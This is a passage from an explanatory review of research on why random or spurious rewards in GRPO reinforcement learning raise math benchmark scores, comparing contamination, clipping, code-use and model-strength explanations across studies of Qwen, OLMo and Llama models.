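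Their main model was the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2, which has saved copies, or checkpoints, available from throughout its original training. After general pretraining, the model went through "mid-training" on selected material that included grade-school mathematics. The later checkpoints had therefore been trained on similar problems, but they are very unlikely to have memorized answers to newly generated ones.

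None of the 200 runs that started from pretraining checkpoints ended at 50% accuracy or higher, but 15 of the 96 from mid-training checkpoints did. The eight runs from the first mid-training checkpoint started at 13.5%. Four of them ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the mean gain across all eight was 26.8 points. Random rewards can therefore produce large gains even when the model has no stored answers to retrieve.

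Such gains were not typical, however. The mean gain at each of the 12 mid-training checkpoints ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and the average over all 96 runs was only about 3.7. Of the 35 runs that reached 50% at some evaluation, only 15 were still there at the end. Mao and colleagues' main charts emphasize the best run at each checkpoint, which shows what is possible, but someone training without an answer key could not tell which run that was.

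The scores also depend on how the evaluation program finds the answer. The main program accepts a number in any of several places. Under a stricter rule that requires the answer on its own marked line, all 15 high-scoring runs fall below 50%, and 11 score zero. These models often gave the correct answer in the wrong place, so the random rewards evidently did not teach them the requested format.

Mao and colleagues attribute the gains to what they call reachability, the highest average performance a model can attain with specified training methods and a fixed budget. Two models with the same current score can differ in reachability. For example, two pretraining checkpoints both scored 3.5%, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55.0%.

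To separate this property from the quality of a model's own answers, they trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and a later one from early mid-training, on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, and the earlier one gained 2.9. When the earlier checkpoint had written them, the later one gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6.

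The 13.7-point average comes mostly from a few large improvements. The later checkpoint gained more in 11 of the 16 pairs and less in five, a difference that was not statistically significant in the sign test Mao and colleagues had planned (p = 0.21 before correction for multiple tests). The result also depends on how answers are scored. Some models answer the question and then invent another one, and the main scoring program may grade the answer to the invented question. When a second program ignored that extra text, the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5% and the later one at 14.5%, reversing their order. After training on its own responses, the later checkpoint averaged 39.3%, slightly below the earlier one's starting score. Random updates may therefore have restored a way of answering that mid-training had disrupted.

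Another experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens. With the mathematics instruction still in the prompt, the last mid-training checkpoint rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in its best run. The mean over 32 runs was 17.5%, three points below the starting score, and eight runs ended at 5% or below. Without the instruction and the question-and-answer markers, every run stayed between 14.5% and 23.0%. The instruction thus made the scores change more but did not raise them on average.

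Mao and colleagues also ran the random-token experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and the Llama-3.1-8B base model, with eight runs for each type of prompt. With the instruction, Qwen's final scores ranged from 0% to 91.5%, with four runs improving and four getting worse. Its mean gain was 6.6 points with a standard error of about 10, which is indistinguishable from zero. Llama's best run reached 64.0%, but its mean score fell by 8.9 points. Without the instruction, Qwen gained 2.0 points on average and Llama lost 5.9.

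These results are compatible with the unstable training on RandomCalculation but contrast with the consistent gains Shao and colleagues reported for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Contamination could explain that consistency, but so could the model's greater skill at competition problems or its recovery from the template.

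## How random rewards could bring back memorized answers, and the rival accounts

The third premise requires a mechanism by which random rewards make a model recall answers. Wu and colleagues take theirs from Shao and colleagues, who traced a learning signal to clipping in GRPO. But clipping would strengthen anything the model already does with confidence, whether or not it comes from memory.

### What clipping does to a random reward

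GRPO samples a batch of answers and then updates the model several times on that batch, eight times in Shao and colleagues' experiments. For each token it computes the ratio r of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. It then maximizes

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here A is the advantage and ε is the clip ratio, 0.2 in these experiments. The clip function replaces any r below 0.8 with 0.8 and any r above 1.2 with 1.2.

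A positive advantage raises the token's probability until r reaches 1.2, and a negative one lowers it until r reaches 0.8. Beyond those limits, clipping cancels updates that would carry the token further away but not those that would bring it back. Random rewards make positive and negative advantages equally strong on average, which leaves three cases:

- Between 0.8 and 1.2, the upward and downward pushes cancel.
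- Above 1.2, only negative advantages still count, so the net push is down.
- Below 0.8, only positive advantages still count, so the net push is up.

Suppose a token starts at a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push it up. The same is true of any token that starts above about 0.83. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and clipping pushes it back if it passes either one. If a token starts at 0.02, clipping pushes it down as soon as it passes 0.024.

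Wu and colleagues' formula supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that training keeps raising the probability of confident tokens. The token at 0.85 gets no net push until its probability falls below 0.68, so clipping partly reverses large decreases but doesn't steadily raise the probability. Because chance increases are not reversed, the probability could still drift upward over many batches.

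The drift would favor memorized answers if the model gives their tokens a high probability. To check this, Wu and colleagues took 100 problems from MATH-500 and 100 from the 10-step arithmetic set and measured the probability of the digits in the trained model's answers. On MATH-500, the probabilities were high before and after training with random rewards. On the arithmetic problems, they varied widely, and 0.5 was a typical value.

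A model can also assign high probabilities to answers it has not memorized. Once it has worked a problem out, it gives the answer a probability close to one, while the digits of a long decimal stay uncertain because the arithmetic is hard. Wu and colleagues write that the model retrieves its answers after learning the answer format, which starts with a low probability. Clipping disfavors unlikely tokens, so something else would have to teach the format.

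### Reasoning in Python

Shao and colleagues apply the same mechanism to a different behavior. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes Python in 65.0% of its MATH-500 responses, although it cannot run the code, and 60.9% of those responses are correct. For responses without code, the June 2025 version of the paper reports accuracy as both 35.0% and 28.0%, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall accuracy of 49.4%.

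With most rewards, the share of responses containing code reached about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards it climbed more slowly, to 95.6%. Training on correct answers also raised the share at first, but it fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

At step 150, the randomly rewarded model solved 78 more problems than before training. The net gain came entirely from the 175 problems it had not initially answered with code, where the number of correct answers rose from 49 to 129. On the 325 problems it had initially answered with code, the number slipped from 198 to 196.

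This fits the code explanation, since the model switched to code on 142 of those 175 problems and its accuracy on them rose from 23.9% to 69.0%. But on the 33 problems it still answered in words, accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 45.5% to 93.9%. The original responses without code may therefore have been poor for some other reason, such as the unfamiliar template. Shao and colleagues call code a case study rather than a complete explanation, and mention reduced repetition as another useful change.

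They also changed the amount of code directly. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%, which is 15.0 of the 21.4 points that random rewards add. When they withheld the reward from any response containing Python, the format reward stopped helping. The incorrect-label reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500 and a smaller gain on AMC and AIME, so code cannot be the only cause. Even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could raise the starting score considerably.

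The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B is harder for this account to explain. It uses code in 92.2% of its responses but scores higher without code (61.5%) than with it (39.9%), so strengthening its habit of using code should lower its score. Correct-answer, majority-vote and incorrect-label rewards made it use less code. Random rewards also raised its score, but Shao and colleagues do not report a similar drop in code use for them.

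The code and memory explanations may also overlap. Shao and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math saw many solutions written with code in pretraining. If these included solutions to the test problems, starting to write a program could prompt the model to recall an answer.

### Similarity before and after training

Wu and colleagues compare the model's responses before and after training to argue that the gains come from memory rather than code. They use ROUGE-L, the measure of shared word order from the partial-prompt tests. A score of 1 means the texts are identical.

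| Reward | MATH-500 | 5-step arithmetic | 10-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.555 | 0.225 | 0.193 |
| Random | 0.601 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
| Incorrect majority label | 0.563 | 0.251 | 0.279 |

Responses to MATH-500 changed much less than responses to the arithmetic problems, and token probabilities also shifted less. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was retrieving stored text.

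But training on correct answers also gives 0.555 on MATH-500, and they credit that training with finding new ways of reasoning. The difference between correct and random rewards is only 0.046, compared with 0.35 between MATH-500 and 10-step arithmetic under random rewards, so most of the contrast comes from the type of problem. In a long calculation, one different intermediate result changes every number after it. Random rewards might also leave responses more similar simply because they teach the model less.

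Another weakness of the averages is that they include the many problems the model got right both times or wrong both times. A gain can only come from responses that changed from wrong to right, so the comparison needs to focus on those.

### Looking for memory inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Yan, Li and colleagues do study that group, by examining the internal workings of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version trained with spurious rewards. They first measured perplexity, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 4 means its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

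When Qwen was trained on incorrect labels, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the Qwen model, answer perplexity stayed high. Yan and colleagues infer that the model was forming a shortcut from the question to a stored answer at the expense of its general language ability. The fall in answer perplexity is weak evidence for this on its own, since any training that makes correct answers more likely would lower their perplexity.

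To locate the shortcut, Yan and colleagues copied internal signals from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and checked how much of the trained model's accuracy carried over. Each of the model's 28 successive layers has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which researchers often regard as a store of learned facts. Signals from the feed-forward blocks carried over more of the accuracy than those from the attention blocks. The effect stayed strong up to layer 20 and dropped at layer 21.

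They interpret layers 18 to 20 as triggering the retrieval of an answer and the later layers as adapting to that signal. The effect was already strong in earlier layers, though, so this experiment locates its end more clearly than its start. A separate analysis found that the internal paths for the two groups of questions diverge most at layers 18 to 20.

Several interventions test whether these layers matter:

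- **Restoring old weights.** Putting the untrained model's feed-forward weights back into layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on "leaked" questions from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on MinervaMath. Doing this to layers 21 and 22 cost 6 and 10 points.
- **Scaling neurons.** Turning down ten selected neurons in layer 18 lowered the score on the contaminated sets by 3.8 points, and turning them up raised it by 4.4. There was no systematic effect on the clean set.
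- **Intervening selectively.** A detector decided for each question whether to weaken 50 neurons in layer 19. It fired on 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that training had turned from wrong to right, and the model lost 19 of the 128. It never fired on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

These experiments show that the layers contribute to the correct answers, but are less informative about whether the answers come from memory. Yan and colleagues chose the neurons partly by how well their output matched the tokens of the correct answer, so strengthening them could also help a model that had calculated the answer. The selective intervention also left 109 of the 128 new successes in place.

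A more basic problem is how Yan and colleagues define "leaked." They apply the label to every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterward. Adapting to the template or switching to code would also turn wrong answers into right ones, so the definition assumes much of what the study sets out to show. When wrong answers on LiveMathBench become right, they attribute the change to format and latent ability.

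The definition also implies that the untrained model should get every leaked MATH-500 question wrong, yet it scores 78% on them. Presumably the selection and the later test used different settings or samples. If so, the untrained model could already solve many of the "leaked" questions under slightly different conditions.

A second difficulty is MinervaMath, which Yan and colleagues count as contaminated. They selected it and MATH-500 because spurious rewards changed scores on those two benchmarks the most. But Wu and colleagues found almost no memorized text in MinervaMath. When given 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 2.9% of them, close to Llama's 2.2%.

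Yan and colleagues report that, after training, the model became much better at completing the MinervaMath questions it had gone from answering wrong to answering right. The partial-prompt test may therefore have missed some contamination in the untrained model. If it didn't, MinervaMath is an example of spurious rewards producing large gains without contamination.

### Do the gains depend on clipping?

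If clipping causes the gains, they should disappear without it. Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They deleted it from the formula in one, and in the other two they changed the batch sizes so that GRPO updated the model only once per batch, which keeps r at 1. Without clipping, random rewards brought no reliable improvement over 650 steps. The model's average token probability also rose only with clipping.

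The comparison is partly confounded, because changing the batch sizes also cut the number of updates by a factor of eight. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping from the formula instead, results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs reached high scores. In June 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work, but in the abstract of their February 2026 revision they present clipping as the explanation.

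*Exploration vs Exploitation* reports nearly the opposite result. Its experiments use the same model, training problems and main settings, with several independent runs both with and without clipping. Random rewards often raised the MATH-500 score in the runs without clipping, while the score sometimes fell in the runs with it. Clipping was active on at most 0.2% of tokens.

The paper also calculates that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is limited evidence against clipping as the cause, because the ratio compares only absolute sizes. With random rewards the ordinary part averages out to zero, while the small clipping correction can add up over hundreds of steps if it keeps pushing in the same direction. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence that clipping isn't necessary for the gains.

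Those runs also challenge the idea that the gains come from growing confidence. The paper tracks entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible responses. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but scores could improve in either case. Strengthening tokens that were already probable doesn't easily explain how a model could gain from random rewards while becoming less certain.

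Part of the disagreement may be due to chance, because random-reward runs in the OLMo experiments differ so much between seeds. *Exploration vs Exploitation* also cites Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to evaluation artifacts and details of the algorithm.

### Why stronger models might gain

In place of clipping and contamination, *Exploration vs Exploitation* proposes that random rewards help models that already answer most training problems correctly. It calculates how much useful signal is lost when coin flips replace the answer key. Suppose n_c of G sampled answers are correct. With an answer key, the group's mean reward is n_c/G. The correct answers together therefore score n_c(1 − n_c/G) above the mean. The paper defines "damage" as the part of this sum that random rewards remove, and finds that it averages

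n_c(G − n_c) / G

For a group of 16 answers, the formula gives these values:

| Correct answers | Signal with answer key | Average signal with coin flips | Average damage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.66 |

The average damage always equals the whole signal, since n_c(G − n_c)/G = n_c(1 − n_c/G). A strong model loses less because it had less to learn from the correct labels. Its updates are also less erratic, which may explain why training curves are smoother for models that start near 70% than for those that start near 50%. But random rewards don't favor correct answers on average, so the formula explains why a strong model has a lower risk of harm but doesn't explain why it would improve.

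The formula is also symmetrical, so it gives the same damage for a model with 4 correct answers out of 16 as for one with 12, although the paper uses it to explain why weak models do worse. The paper adds that in strong models a smaller share of the damage comes from rewarding wrong answers, but the total is still the same.

The experimental evidence for the strength account comes from a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of its reasoning model R1. When trained on random rewards without clipping, the model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 when the updates became too large. It also improved with clipping. Ordinary Llama models had gained little or got worse, but this result is good evidence that the effect is not confined to Qwen.

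It is much weaker evidence against contamination. *Exploration vs Exploitation* states that the model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. It counters that the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not gain as much. That would show at most that contamination alone is not enough to produce the gains. Shao and colleagues also did see this smaller model improve, though only after about 100 steps. The distilled Llama may also have gained by learning to finish within the limit of 8,192 tokens per response.

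### What would separate the accounts

The question was still open in October 2026, when Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in the programs that assign rewards. They list contamination, model strength, and clipping that amplifies code reasoning as competing explanations, and note that the studies supporting these explanations differ in prompts, clipping and models. Of the 46 studies they reviewed that train a model, 44 use Qwen. They recommend testing several model families on benchmarks newer than the models, with repeated runs and results for individual problems.

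Results for individual problems would be especially useful because Wu and colleagues' test already identifies which MATH-500 problems the untrained model can recite. If random rewards bring back memorized answers, the gains should be concentrated on those problems, after allowing for difficulty. If random rewards instead lead the model to use code or undo the effect of the template, the problems it cannot recite should improve about as much as those it can.

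Changing the numbers in a problem would test for stored answers more directly. A model that has recovered a method should get the new answer, whereas recall would tend to produce the old one. Shao and colleagues observed that even before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in common benchmark problems change, which counts against simple answer recall. The test would be most informative on problems that the model solves only after that training.

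Researchers could settle the role of clipping with many runs with and without it, using the same number of updates. The most decisive experiment on contamination would be to create it deliberately. Researchers could take a model with no trace of a benchmark, continue pretraining two copies on the same mathematics, and add the test problems and answers to only one copy's data. If random rewards then helped only that copy, contamination would be the cause, but if both copies improved equally, contamination would not be needed to explain the gains.
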